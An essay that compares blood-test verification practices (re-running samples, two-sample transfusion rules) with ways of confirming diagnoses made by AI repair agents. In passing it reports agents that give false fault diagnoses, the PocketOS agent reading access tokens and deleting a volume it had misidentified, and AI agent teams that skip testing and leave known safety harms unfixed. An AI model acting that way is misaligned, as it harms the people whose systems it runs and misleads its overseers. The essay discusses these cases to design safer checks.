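The failed control server shows that the checker's readings are unreliable, but the checkout servers may still be faulty. A broken network, for example, could cut off both the checker and the customers. If orders had fallen to 90 a minute, the agent would have strong evidence of a real fault despite the unreliable checker. Similarly, the woman whose creatinine result the software withheld was ill even though her samples failed every inspection. So when a data check fails, the agent should turn to another source of evidence or a person rather than close the alert.

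### Separating the checks from the repairs

An instruction to "only look" may not stop an agent from changing something. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, enforce the separation with permissions. Their system divides the work among four AI agents:

- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but cannot run commands on the system.
- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing programs or fetching logs.
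- The Executor can change the system, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. It can ask for one more round of reading before it acts, and it logs every action.
- The Compressor shortens the raw output for the Observer, which sees nothing else.

One of their examples starts with the deletion of a storage setting. The Observer had the Probe list the programs, and many were crashing or waiting. A second look showed that the databases' requests for storage were pending because the setting no longer existed. The Executor waited until then to recreate the setting, delete the pending requests and restart the programs. The Probe confirmed that all 12 were running. The task took 19 minutes.

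Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 AIOpsLab tasks. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1%, compared with 43.0% for STRATUS, an earlier multi-agent system, and 14.7% for the benchmark's basic agent. AOI solved seven of the 13 repair tasks, and STRATUS solved three. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating reading from writing, but AOI also manages memory differently, and these comparisons do not isolate the two effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, solved ten of the repair tasks with the basic agent, three more than GPT-4o-mini solved with AOI's safer design.

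Their headline score of 66.3%, from the open model Qwen3-14B, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The single-attempt average of 38.6% is more relevant to live systems, where a failed attempt may already have done damage. Both figures measure solved tasks, not how many harmful changes the permissions prevented.

The benchmark includes three tasks in which nothing is wrong. Over five attempts at each, AOI with Qwen3-14B answered correctly 10 times out of 15 and reported a nonexistent fault in the other five. Newer models may do better, and 15 attempts are too few for a precise rate, but the result shows that read-only access does not prevent false diagnoses.

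Reading more data can make a diagnosis worse. Yang and colleagues trained the Observer on successful investigations, after which it took about 11 steps per task instead of two. On new fault types, its rate of detecting that something was wrong rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but its rate of locating the fault fell slightly, from 22.7% to 18.2%. In one case, the untrained version correctly identified the advertising service as the cause after two steps. The trained version found the same errors but continued investigating and attributed the fault to another service that it had affected. A short checklist with a fixed stopping point may reduce this risk.

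Permissions based on types of command also do not solve the identity problem. In the storage example, deleting the requests was reasonable because they were pending and had no data attached. The same command could destroy data if it targeted storage in use, and a list of approved patterns may not distinguish the two cases. The Executor therefore needs to confirm the exact target just before it acts.

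The reading role needs limits as well. If the Probe can read files that contain access tokens, as the PocketOS agent did, and the system can use the tokens, the separation between reading and writing is not enforced.

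## Running the same test again

If a result passes the first checks, a laboratory can re-run the same sample. For decades, laboratories did this with every critical value before phoning the doctor. The pathologist Peter Howanitz explains in *Critical value repeats* (Paxton, 2010) that repeat testing began when measurements were less precise. Early automated analyzers also lacked sensitive sensors and clot detectors, according to *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values* (Niu, Yan and colleagues, 2013). Without them, an analyzer could draw up a clot or too little fluid and still report a number.

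Laboratories kept re-running tests even as analyzers improved. No regulation requires it, as Perrotta and Lehman pointed out in 2018 in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Imoh, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *Critical values notification*, surveyed Nigerian laboratories in 2015 and found that 66 of the 69 that notified doctors of critical values re-ran them first. At a Turkish hospital, Bozkaya, Kuzu and Şişman (2023), in *Re-Run of Panic-Valued Tests*, showed the laboratory's specialists that re-runs there gave similar results, but the specialists tended to continue because they were afraid of reporting a wrong value.

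### How often the second result differs

Researchers usually test the habit by comparing first and second results and counting the pairs that differ by more than a set limit.

The broadest study was CAP's survey of 86 laboratories, published as *Utility of repeat testing of critical values* (Lehman, Howanitz and colleagues, 2014). Each laboratory was to collect 40 re-run critical values for each of four tests: potassium, glucose, white cells and platelets. Paxton reports that 61% of the laboratories always re-ran critical chemistry results and 53% always re-ran critical blood counts. Each laboratory decided for itself what counted as a significant difference, and only about a quarter had a written policy. By these loose standards, 0.3% of glucose pairs differed significantly, and more than 99% of results stayed critical, according to *Critical lab results* (Higgins, 2014).

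The other studies each cover one laboratory but use fixed limits. Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012, *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*) used the allowable error, the largest error that US standards accept for a given test. Niu and colleagues, at a Chinese military hospital, used CAP's limits. Toll, Liu and colleagues (2011, *Does routine repeat testing of critical values offer any advantage*) studied hemoglobin, white cells, platelets and two clotting times, and applied their own laboratory's tolerance for re-runs.

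| Study | Re-runs | Significant difference | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Up to 40 for each of four tests, in 86 laboratories | Each laboratory's judgment | 0.3% for glucose |
| Deetz and colleagues | 25,553, over 30 chemistry tests | More than the US allowable error | 2.6% |
| Toll and colleagues | About 500 for each of five hematology tests | More than the laboratory's own tolerance | 0% to 2.2%, depending on the test |
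| Niu and colleagues | 601, over four chemistry tests | More than CAP's allowable error, such as 0.5 mmol/L for potassium | 4.0% |

Most of the differences in the two chemistry studies came from values outside the range the analyzer can measure reliably. Deetz and colleagues found 668 errors, only 102 of them inside that range. Niu and colleagues found a difference in 41.4% of the pairs whose first result was outside the range and 2.1% of those whose first result was inside it.

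The differences inside the range were often trivial. Three pairs of potassium results in the Chinese study differed by more than the limit of 0.5, but none exceeded it by more than 0.04. In one pair, the result fell from 6.98 to 6.44, which was just below the hospital's critical limit of 6.5 but still high.

Soleimani, Azadi and colleagues (2021) found far more disagreement in *Termination of Repeat Testing in Chemical Laboratories Based on Practice Guidelines*. About a quarter of the 7,714 re-runs they examined at an Iranian transplant hospital differed by more than the limit. But their limits were much stricter. For a calcium of 10 mg/dL, they allowed a difference of about 0.08, whereas Niu and colleagues allowed about 1.0. Their data also included many very high liver enzyme results, which the analyzer could measure only after staff diluted the specimen. Their figure is therefore weak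 evidence that modern analyzers are unreliable, but it shows how much the choice of limit affects the rate of disagreement.

### What the re-run costs

In the CAP survey, the median delay was at least 10 to 14 minutes in the slowest quarter of laboratories and at least 17 to 21 minutes in the slowest tenth. Later papers often quote 10 to 14 minutes as the delay the survey found, although that figure describes the slower laboratories. Deetz and colleagues found median delays of 5 minutes for blood gases and 17 minutes for glucose.

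Delays were longer at other hospitals. The average delay at the Turkish hospital ranged from 34 minutes for sodium to 67 for creatinine, partly because its analyzer could not repeat one test without also running the patient's other tests. Bhattarai and Thapa (2026), in *Frequency, Causes and Economic Impact of Repeat Testing*, found an average delay of 64 minutes at a hospital in Nepal.

In the CAP survey, a fifth of laboratories said that clinicians had believed a re-run delay harmed a patient's care in the past year. These are opinions, and one person may have answered for each laboratory. *Proper QC of Hematology Critical Values* (Sun, Garcia and Hayden, 2016) gives better evidence that the delay affects treatment. It describes a New York hospital that stopped routine re-runs after more than 950 of them had revealed no clinically important error. The median time to report a critical blood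 count fell by more than half. In 30 patient records, doctors ordered red cells 13 minutes sooner without the re-run, though so few records give only a rough estimate.

A laboratory can also phone the first result at once and re-run the sample afterward. Imoh and colleagues recommend doing this and marking the first result as preliminary. Perrotta and Lehman advise against the label because doctors may act on any value they can see.

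### Errors that a second run repeats

These studies measure whether two results agree, which is different from whether they are right. A simple model shows why. Let *t* be the patient's true value, *s* the error already in the sample, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the random errors of the two measurements. Then

first result = t + s + e₁

second result = t + s + e₂

difference = e₁ − e₂

Comparing two runs of the same sample cancels out any error in the sample itself. Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.2 and hemolysis has added 2.6. The analyzer might report 6.9 and then 6.7. The difference of 0.2 is well within the allowable error, so the re-run appears to confirm the first result, which is 2.7 too high. Similarly, re-running a diluted sample repeats the error from the dilution, and re-running a mislabeled tube tests the wrong patient's sample again. A re-run can detect measurement errors, but these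 are a small share of the errors that laboratories record.

*When Numbers Lie* (Zoubi, 2025) describes a 33-year-old woman who came to an emergency department short of breath. Her hemoglobin was 50 g/L, down from 112 a month earlier, but her pulse and blood pressure were normal and she had no sign of bleeding. The laboratory reported no problem with the analyzer or the sample. Doctors gave her two units of red cells and passed a camera into her stomach to look for a bleed, but found none. The next morning her hemoglobin was 141, a larger rise than two units could explain. A nurse then reported drawing the first sample from an intravenous line. The white cell and platelet counts in that sample were also low, at about half the next day's values, as they would be if fluid from the line had diluted it.

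Zoubi recommends "reflex repeat testing" for critical values that conflict with the patient's condition. The phrase could mean re-running the test on the same sample, which would probably have given another result near 50. But in the detailed instructions, Zoubi tells staff to draw new blood from the other arm.

A re-run does occasionally expose a bad sample. Simões, Magalhães and Eremina (2026), in *Longitudinal agreement of repeated critical haemoglobin measurements*, studied 2,990 critically low hemoglobin results that a Portuguese hospital had re-run over five years. Only nine samples gave results more than 4 g/L apart, and all nine had a fault such as a clot, strands of clotting protein or a wrong label. Clots and poor mixing both make a sample uneven, so the analyzer may draw up different material each time. In the CAP survey, two laboratories produced most of the extreme differences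 in platelet counts, some of them tenfold, probably because staff had not mixed the blood before the first run.

It is less clear how re-running the same tube could expose a wrong label, and Simões and colleagues do not explain this. The nine samples also do not show how many faulty samples the hospital received, because a uniformly diluted sample would have given two matching results.

### When a re-run still helps

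The strongest case for repeating a test is a value outside the analyzer's range. Niu and colleagues' analyzer measured glucose reliably only up to 33.3 mmol/L. Above that, staff diluted the sample, measured it again and corrected for the dilution. In 11 of 25 pairs, the second result differed significantly, and it was always higher. One rose from 70.7 to 96.3 mmol/L. The second run helped because staff had changed the method. But the first result was already high enough to justify an urgent call, so the laboratory did not need the exact figure before phoning.

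A warning from the analyzer is another good reason to repeat a test. Modern analyzers report problems such as too little sample, and Bozkaya and colleagues consider a re-run unnecessary without such a warning. In the Nepalese study, 37% of the 701 re-runs followed a warning or an analyzer error. Bhattarai and Thapa attribute the differences between first and second results mainly to ordinary analytical variation. That hardly explains the change in urea, whose median rose from 7.9 to 22 mg/dL, and some of the first urea results were probably errors. If the warning concerns the sample itself, as with a clot, staff need to inspect the tube or collect another.

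Bedside glucose meters are less reliable than laboratory analyzers, so their critical results are worth repeating. In a CAP study of 50 laboratories (Paxton, 2013), a critical result counted as confirmed if the repeat was within 15 mg/dL of it for low values or within 20% for high ones. At the median laboratory, repeats confirmed only 81.7% of critical results. In another study, which Geaghan (2015) cites in *When Less Is Better*, 54.9% of repeats met similar limits.

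Repeating a meter test normally takes a new drop of blood, so it checks part of the collection as well as the measurement. In the study that Geaghan cites, agreement was higher when staff used the same meter or the same person did both tests. That could mean greater accuracy or the same mistake in both tests. Repeated readings did not protect the man whose test strips reacted to maltose, because the maltose was in his blood each time.

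Written rules reduce the number of re-runs but don't necessarily select the useful ones. When Soleimani and colleagues introduced such rules, the share of tests that staff re-ran fell by 38%, but the share of re-runs that found a significant difference rose only from 23% to 26%. *To Repeat or Not to Repeat* (Wang, 2019) describes how the Cleveland Clinic left more to judgment. The clinic stopped routine re-runs after 100 pairs of glucose results differed by at most 2 mg/dL and 100 pairs of potassium results by at most 0.2 mmol/L, but staff could still repeat any test they doubted.

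### Repeated queries and probes

For a repair agent, repeating a query helps if the first answer got lost or arrived incomplete. But if the monitoring database has stored a wrong value, it will return that value again.

As in the laboratory, repeating a test is more useful if the method changes. A health check that times out after five seconds cannot distinguish a server that would answer in six from one that would never answer. Repeating the check with a 30-second limit can distinguish them, much as diluting a sample gives a usable reading for a very high glucose level.

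Many systems build re-runs into their health checks by acting only after several probes (single checks) fail in a row. Suppose that a healthy machine fails 1% of probes at random, perhaps because the network drops a message. If the failures are independent, the chance that three given probes all fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Even so, false alarms would be common in a large system. With a probe every ten seconds, 1,000 machines receive 8.64 million probes a day, so random failures would cause about nine false alarms a day. Acting on every single failure would cause about 86,000.

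The calculation fails if the monitor has a lasting fault, such as a wrong address or a blocked network path, because all three probes will then fail together. Let *p* be the chance of a random failure and *q* the chance that the monitor has a lasting fault. A healthy machine will fail *n* probes in a row with probability

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.1% with one probe and 0.1% with three. The three-probe figure is about a thousand times the one-in-a-million figure, and nearly all of it comes from the monitor, so ten probes would still give 0.1%.

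Short disturbances also break the assumption of independence. If half of all failures are followed by another, for instance because network trouble lasts several probes, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. Spacing the probes further apart would help with brief trouble but delay the response to a real fault.

Requiring consecutive failures can also miss a machine that is faulty only some of the time, because one successful probe resets the count. The table compares three rules over five probes, assuming that failures are independent and that a healthy machine fails 1% of probes and a faulty one 80%.

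| Rule | Chance of a false alarm on the healthy machine | Chance of detecting the faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| Three failures in a row | 0.0003% | 72% |
| Any three failures out of five | 0.001% | 94% |

Requiring three failures out of five is the better choice here because it detects many more real faults with a tiny increase in false alarms. A lasting fault in the monitor would trigger all three rules.

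An agent also needs a rule, set in advance, for when two readings disagree. Laboratories handle this inconsistently. Of the 66 Nigerian laboratories that re-ran critical values, 18 reported the average, nine the most critical value and eight the least critical. In the CAP survey, 86% of laboratories did not report a critical chemistry value if the second result was significantly different and no longer critical, although most had used the same analyzer for both runs. Coming later does not make the second result more trustworthy. An agent that closes an alert after one successful probe makes the same mistake. It should keep both readings and continue watching.

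### Asking the same model again

An agent can also ask its language model to repeat a diagnosis. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second answer may differ even if the data have not changed. Some answers from Bi and colleagues' weakest model differed in this way across repeated runs. If the model names the shopping-cart service once and the inventory service the next time, the diagnosis is uncertain and the agent should not yet repair either service.

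Agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence. The model reads the same telemetry, so a wrong log misleads it every time, and any systematic weakness in its reasoning remains. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is an even weaker test, because the model can see its first answer and may defend it.

A vote among several models can fail in the same way. Every agent that Clark and colleagues tested on the faulty disk attributed the problem to the application, so a vote among them would have unanimously picked the wrong cause.

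## Taking a second, independent sample

Retesting the same tube of blood cannot show that it came from the wrong patient. To catch that error, transfusion laboratories ask for a second, separately collected sample and issue group-matched blood only if both samples show the same blood group. This rule depends on the two samples being independent, which they often are not.

### The rule and the error it targets

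People with blood group O carry antibodies against group A and group B red cells. If they receive group A blood, the antibodies attack the donated cells, which can kill the patient.

The rule targets wrong-blood-in-tube (WBIT) errors, in which someone draws blood from the wrong patient and labels it with the intended patient's details, or draws it from the intended patient and labels it with someone else's. Dunbar and Kaufman's *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors* covers 331 of these errors from 36 centers in 11 countries. In 158 of them the blood was drawn from the wrong patient, and in 166 the tubes were mislabeled.

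SHOT's *Why two samples?* (2018) explains the rule to hospital staff. In a routine case it works as follows:

1. A member of staff identifies the patient, draws blood and labels the tube at the bedside.
2. The laboratory tests the blood group and searches its records for an earlier result.
3. If it finds one and the groups match, the earlier result serves as the confirmation.
4. If it finds none, it asks for another sample. Someone, ideally a different person, identifies the patient again and draws new blood.
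5. If the two groups match, the laboratory issues blood of that group.

Hospitals with secure electronic identification at the bedside may skip the second sample, and in an emergency the laboratory issues blood without waiting for it. Most patients never need a second sample because the laboratory already has their blood group on record, which was the case as much as 86% of the time in a study cited by SHOT.

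One SHOT case shows the error the rule should prevent. A man in his 60s had heart bypass surgery, received four units of group A red cells and went home apparently well. Two weeks later he was in critical care with poor kidney function and falling hemoglobin, both of which can happen when antibodies destroy donated cells. He was group O, but the sample taken before his surgery had come from another patient, and nobody had taken the second sample that hospital policy required.

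### How often a tube contains the wrong patient's blood

The Welsh Government's *Pre-Transfusion Sample taking Compliance with the confirmatory sample rule* (2024), a notice to hospitals, quotes an estimate of 1 in 2,000 samples. Exact rates are hard to establish because a laboratory usually needs a second result to notice the error. Even with one, it will miss a swap between two people with the same blood group.

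In *Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors*, Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues tried to correct for these silent errors. They compared 16 hospitals that identified patients manually with four that used electronic identification, such as wristband scanning, for some or all samples. The recorded error rates were 1 in 10,110 at the manual hospitals and 1 in 35,806 at the others. After correction, the rates were 1 in 3,046 and 1 in 14,606, about a fifth as high at the hospitals using electronic identification.

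In Britain, the National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2022) found the reverse. Four fully electronic sites recorded 11 WBIT errors in 17,601 samples in one month, or 1 in 1,600, while the rate at 21 sites that did everything by hand was 1 in 9,268. But six of the 11 errors came from a single site, and the audit draws no conclusion from so few. Kaufman and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they had more than two million samples, although hospitals that can afford scanners may also differ in other ways.

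The audit shows that scanners don't prevent every error. In 43 of Dunbar and Kaufman's cases, staff had not used the available system or had used it wrongly, for instance by scanning a wristband that was not on the patient. SHOT's *Essential standards for safe transfusion in clinical IT systems* (2026) is meant to prevent such misuse. The software must make the user scan the wristband first, stop the process if it does not match, and print the label only at the patient's side. If collection takes too long, the user has to start again with a new scan.

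Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy's *Near Miss*, a chapter of SHOT's report on 2025, counts 992 WBIT reports, the most SHOT has received in a year. Staff caught these errors before they caused harm. Of the reports, 719 gave the blood groups of both the intended patient and the sample, and in 336 of those (47%) the patient could have received incompatible red cells. The share among all WBIT errors is probably lower, because swaps between people of the same blood group don't carry this risk and rarely come to light.

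Staff had hand-labeled 86% of the reported samples for which the labeling method was known. This does not show that handwriting is riskier, since most British hospitals still label by hand.

The audit recorded about 1 error in 5,700 samples in 2022, up from 1 in 8,500 in 2012, but suggests that the two-sample rule itself may have revealed errors that would previously have gone undetected.

### Samples taken together

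Some doctors fill two tubes from one needle stick, write different times on the labels and send the tubes separately. If they are at the wrong bedside, both samples come from the wrong patient, and the laboratory sees matching blood groups.

The Welsh Government cites a SHOT survey of UK emergency doctors in which 65% of respondents said they had done this. Better training seems unlikely to end the practice. In a 2018 survey of junior doctors in Wales, 83% knew why the laboratory wanted a confirmatory sample, but 91% said staff sometimes ignored the procedure. Four fifths thought more education would not get everyone to comply. In 2023 a junior doctor in Wales was suspended for three months over two falsified request forms, and the practice was described at the hearing as "just an admin thing".

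Gopee and Morton surveyed 22 junior doctors at a Birmingham hospital that had had several such errors. All of them knew the rule, yet 82% had taken both samples at once, and 41% did so frequently. Most (91%) overestimated the WBIT rate for transfusion samples. More than half wrongly believed that a patient whose blood group had been recorded five years earlier needed two new samples, so some of the duplicate tubes were probably unnecessary. The survey is small and comes from a hospital with a known problem, but its results agree with those of the larger surveys.

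Five of the Birmingham doctors had asked a colleague to sign the second tube. This makes the samples look independent on paper, but nobody identifies the patient a second time. SHOT (2025) describes a case from an overcrowded emergency department in which one nurse took two samples and a second nurse was given them to label. The two tubes carried labels from two different people, and both tested as O D-negative. The match would have looked like confirmation if the laboratory had not had records of four earlier samples from the patient, all O D-positive. The laboratory rejected both new samples and asked for fresh ones.

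The rule is least able to detect errors in which the second sample was drawn at the same time as the first, so records of detected errors are weak evidence of how common this workaround is. Only two of the 260 errors that Dunbar and Kaufman could classify were of this kind.

### The effect of a shared error

A short formula shows how much damage the workaround does. Let *e* be the chance that a sample comes from the wrong patient, and *s* the share of pairs that staff take together. In a pair taken together, a single mistake makes both samples wrong, which happens with probability *e*. In a pair taken separately, both are wrong only after two mistakes, with probability *e*². Overall,

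chance that both samples are wrong = s·e + (1 − s)·e²

If *e* is 1 in 2,000 and staff take 10% of pairs together, this gives

0.1 × 0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.0005² = 0.0000502

or about 1 in 20,000. With full independence it would be 1 in 4 million.

| Share of pairs taken together | Chance that both samples are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 4,000 |
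| 100% | 1 in 2,000 |

The 10% is an illustration. The surveys asked doctors whether they had ever taken samples together, which is different from the share of pairs.

Shared errors make up most of the total unless *s* is tiny. The two terms are equal only when *s* is about equal to *e*, which here means 1 pair in 2,000. When *s* is 10%, halving each sample's error rate would only halve the risk, whereas cutting the share of joint draws to 1% would reduce it by about nine tenths.

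Published estimates can depend on this assumption without stating it. *Implementation of a blood bank generated tube for second blood group determination* (Obaidallah, Downie and colleagues) cites a calculation that two independent samples reduce the risk of issuing the wrong blood from 1 in 630 to 1 in 396,000. Because 396,000 is almost exactly 630 squared, the calculation assumes that the two samples share no errors. If 10% of pairs were taken together and so shared any error, the risk would be about 1 in 6,200.

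The formula is a simplification. Two separate mistakes would often produce two different blood groups, which the laboratory would notice, so *e*² overstates the danger from independent pairs. But samples drawn hours apart can still share an error. Dunbar and Kaufman found five cases in which the patient wore the wrong wristband and eight in which staff had registered the wrong patient. A second careful check against that wristband or record could repeat the mistake, so such pairs also belong in *s*.

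### A tube that only the blood bank supplies

Sunnybrook hospital in Toronto changed the equipment instead of relying on instructions. It had required a second sample since 2005, but 16 times in 2010 its blood bank received two samples for the same patient at the same time. From 2011, if the first sample was less than 24 hours old, the second had to arrive in a special tube that only the blood bank could supply. A porter brought the empty tube to the ward in a bag marked with the patient's details, and staff labeled the tube at the bedside. The tube first had a blue top, but other tests used the same tube, so the hospital switched to a tan one.

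Obaidallah and colleagues compared the years before and after the hospital introduced the special tube. The rate of detected WBIT errors did not change significantly, and staff reported no delays to transfusions or procedures because of the tube. The tube added about 791 Canadian dollars to the yearly cost of second samples, which was roughly 10,000 dollars in total. The hospital reported no transfusions of an incompatible blood group before or after the change.

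The unchanged detection rate is weak evidence that the tube made no difference. In 2018, only 869 of the hospital's 27,646 blood-group samples needed a second sample. At the hospital's overall rate of 1 error in 1,330, fewer than one of those 869 patients would have had a wrong first sample. Even if the second sample had caught every such error, the yearly total of about 24 detected errors would hardly have changed.

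A hospital in Milwaukee uses a similar method, with a pink-topped tube that the blood bank sends only after the first sample has arrived. Glisch, Jawa and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a two-sample process for prevention of ABO mistransfusions*, audited 2,702 new patients. Of these, 824 received red cells, none from an incompatible group. At an error rate of 1 in 2,000, though, fewer than one wrong first sample would be expected among those 824 patients.

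The Milwaukee blood bank also accepts a tube left over from an earlier draw, provided the label shows who collected it and when. This spared a third of the patients another needle. The leftover sample is likely to be independent because it was collected at a different time and for a different purpose.

These tubes make it hard to fill both samples at once. They cannot ensure that anyone reads the wristband a second time, so the hospital still depends on staff to identify the patient.

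Making doctors aware of the risk may matter as much as taking the second sample. *Implementing a check sample (second sample) policy in Groote Schuur Hospital*, from the International Society of Blood Transfusion, describes a Cape Town hospital that could not afford to make second samples compulsory. The blood service explained the risk to doctors and asked for a second sample when the case was not urgent. Recorded "wrong blood in tube" (WBIT) errors fell from 1 in 2,000 samples to 1 in 18,000. Second samples should reveal more errors, so the fall suggests that staff made fewer. The blood service attributes the change mainly to awareness, but without a comparison group, the effect of awareness can't be separated from that of the second samples.

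### A different method or a different day

A fresh sample does not help if something in the patient's blood causes the wrong result. The women with false hCG results had interfering antibodies in every sample, and only a different kind of test revealed the error.

HIV testing includes this kind of confirmation. The usual US sequence starts with a test that detects both HIV antibodies and a protein from the virus. If it is positive, the laboratory runs a different antibody test, which also distinguishes the two types of HIV. If that test is negative or unclear, the laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material. This third test is needed because a recently infected person may not have antibodies yet, so disagreement between the first two tests could mean a false alarm or an early infection. All three tests can use blood from one draw, so the sequence does not protect against a mislabeled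 tube.

A diabetes diagnosis requires two abnormal results unless the patient clearly has very high glucose, for instance in a diabetic crisis. The results can come from different tests at the same time or from the same test on two occasions. A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more counts as abnormal, as does an HbA1c of 6.5% or more. HbA1c is the share of hemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects average glucose over roughly three months. Using two different tests at one visit guards against the weaknesses of either test, but a patient mix-up at that visit could affect both results.

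The two tests often disagree. In *Discordance Between Fasting Plasma Glucose- and HbA1c-Based Glycemic Classifications*, a study of older adults in Thailand, they gave different classifications for about a quarter of the participants. Fasting glucose reflects a single morning and HbA1c reflects several months, so the two can differ without either result being spurious.

Screening for early type 1 diabetes looks for antibodies that appear long before symptoms, as the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. *International consensus guidance for general population screening for islet autoantibodies* describes a "rule of 2s", which requires two different antibodies, two test methods and two consecutive samples. The second method guards against false positives peculiar to the first, and the second sample against poor sample handling and brief rises in the signal. In a good confirmation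 rule, as in this one, each repetition is there to catch a stated error.

### Independent readings for a repair agent

By the same standard, an agent should first identify the error that could have caused the alert, then choose a reading that avoids it. Three kinds of reading avoid many of the errors described earlier.

| Second reading | What it avoids | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check the machine from another network | A broken path between the first checker and the machine | A wrong address that both checkers use |
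| Perform a customer's task, such as a test purchase | Faults in the monitoring system | A broken server that other servers are covering for |
| Look up the target's identifier in the hosting company's inventory | A wrong assumption about what the target is | An inventory that is itself out of date |

In the AWS outage, new checking servers went into service before they had received all their network settings. A second check from an older server with a working network path would probably have found the load balancers healthy, while one from another new server in the same condition could have repeated the false failure.

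Two readings can also agree on a symptom without confirming its cause. When the database's addresses vanished from the directory, a health check and a test purchase that relied on the directory would both have failed. Those failures would have shown that customers had a problem, but they would not have justified replacing the database servers. The agent has to confirm the specific fact that justifies the repair.

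The formula for paired samples applies here too. If two checks each wrongly report a failure once in 1,000 times, and 10% of those errors are common to both, they will both be wrong about once in 10,000 times, rather than the once in a million expected if their errors were independent. To estimate the overlap, an engineer can list every component between the machine and the agent for each reading and mark those on both lists.

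An agent can sometimes use data that somebody else has already collected, as the Milwaukee blood bank did with leftover tubes. For example, a payment company's record of completed sales does not depend on the shop's own monitoring.

Looking up the target's identity needs the most care before a destructive repair. If the PocketOS agent had reread its own notes, it would only have repeated its wrong assumption about the volume. In a separate lookup, the agent would give the hosting company the volume's identifier and ask which environment and programs use it. As with SHOT's wristband scan, the result should expire if the agent takes too long to act.

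Small mismatches in identity deserve suspicion. When Kaufman and colleagues had laboratories test samples rejected for labeling errors, an estimated 1 in 28 contained the wrong patient's blood, about a hundred times the rate for samples in general at hospitals that identified patients manually. If a server's name matches the alert but its region does not, the agent should treat the mismatch as a warning that it may have the wrong server, rather than dismiss it as a typo.

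### When a second agent counts as independent

A company might have a second AI agent confirm the first one's diagnosis. If the second agent reads only the first one's summary, it is like a colleague who signs the second blood tube without checking the patient's wristband. When one clinician collects both blood samples, *Attestation by a SECOND licensed clinician*, from the University of California, San Francisco, requires another clinician to compare the name and record number on the wristband with those on the tube.

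Adding people can make a check less likely. In one of Rosa and colleagues' cases, a doctor took a blood sample and gave it to a second doctor to label, who had no access to the printer and passed the sample to a nurse. The nurse was reluctant to label someone else's sample but didn't feel able to object. The tube contained the wrong blood, and the laboratory caught the error only because the patient had an earlier record.

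Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The instructions set a safety goal and a cost goal, but no program could meet both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

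A stronger model does not always make a team more careful. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent. With two older models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview team was less likely than the single agent to test the complete program and to discover that it missed patients. When the team did discover harm, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. Across the five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This finding is a correlation and relies on another Claude model's classification of behaviors in the transcripts, but it fits the explanation that each agent left the overall result to the others.

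Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a single agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of the program. The specification alone did not make agents test more.

The teams in the experiment wrote software rather than confirming alerts. Every team used copies of one model, so the experiment cannot show whether a second agent on a different model would check more. It does suggest that "review this diagnosis" is a poor instruction. A better one makes the second agent responsible for answering a specific question, such as whether customers can complete a purchase, and gives it the means to find out.

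The second agent should also answer before it sees the first one's conclusion. Suppose each agent names the wrong cause 13% of the time, in line with the best results on RCAtlas. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1.7% of the time. If the second followed the first in half of cases, both would be wrong 7.3% of the time.

Using a different model may reduce the overlap but won't remove it, as the faulty disk case showed, so the second agent also needs different data.

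A second checker can still notice omissions. The *2024 bedside transfusion audit report* from NHSBT, the British blood service, found that when two people independently checked a transfusion, it was more likely that at least one of them had covered every step. A second agent with the same data as the first can likewise notice that nobody looked at the recent changes, even though it can't tell whether the data are true.

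### When two readings disagree

If two samples labelled as the same patient's give different blood groups, the laboratory cannot tell from the groups alone which sample is wrong. It cannot assume the older result is correct. In 58 of the 992 reports from 2025, the wrong sample was one already on the patient's record, and a confirmatory sample often revealed the error. The safe response is to collect a new sample, with full identification of the patient.

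An error in one test should also cast doubt on others from the same collection. In another of the 2025 cases, a patient's blood count did not fit earlier results, and a repeat showed that the first tube held someone else's blood. The hospital then rejected the chemistry and transfusion samples taken at the same time. If an agent finds that a collector has attached the wrong machine's name to one metric, it should distrust everything else from that collector until somebody finds the cause.

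When two readings disagree, a repair agent should first postpone any repair that depends on the disputed reading. It should then check that both readings refer to the same machine and the same moment. If they do, both may still be correct, as when a patient has a normal fasting glucose and a high HbA1c. For example, a server can fail its health check while customers notice nothing because other servers have taken over its work. That server may need repair, but the evidence does not support restarting the whole service.

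If the readings truly conflict, the agent needs a third reading, taken by a method that shares as little as possible with the first two, just as a laboratory tests for HIV's genetic material when two antibody tests disagree. Going with the majority is unsafe because readings can share a fault. For example, two failed health checks that used the same broken network path should not outweigh a successful test purchase. If no independent third reading is available, the agent should give a person both results and explain how it obtained each.

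The agent should not edit the records to remove the conflict. Rosa and colleagues describe a midwife who registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another woman with the same name and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the date of birth was different, assumed a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory found the mistake when the new sample's blood group did not match the earlier one. An agent could make the same mistake if it finds a volume listed as "production" where its task specifies "staging", changes the label to "staging" and deletes the volume.

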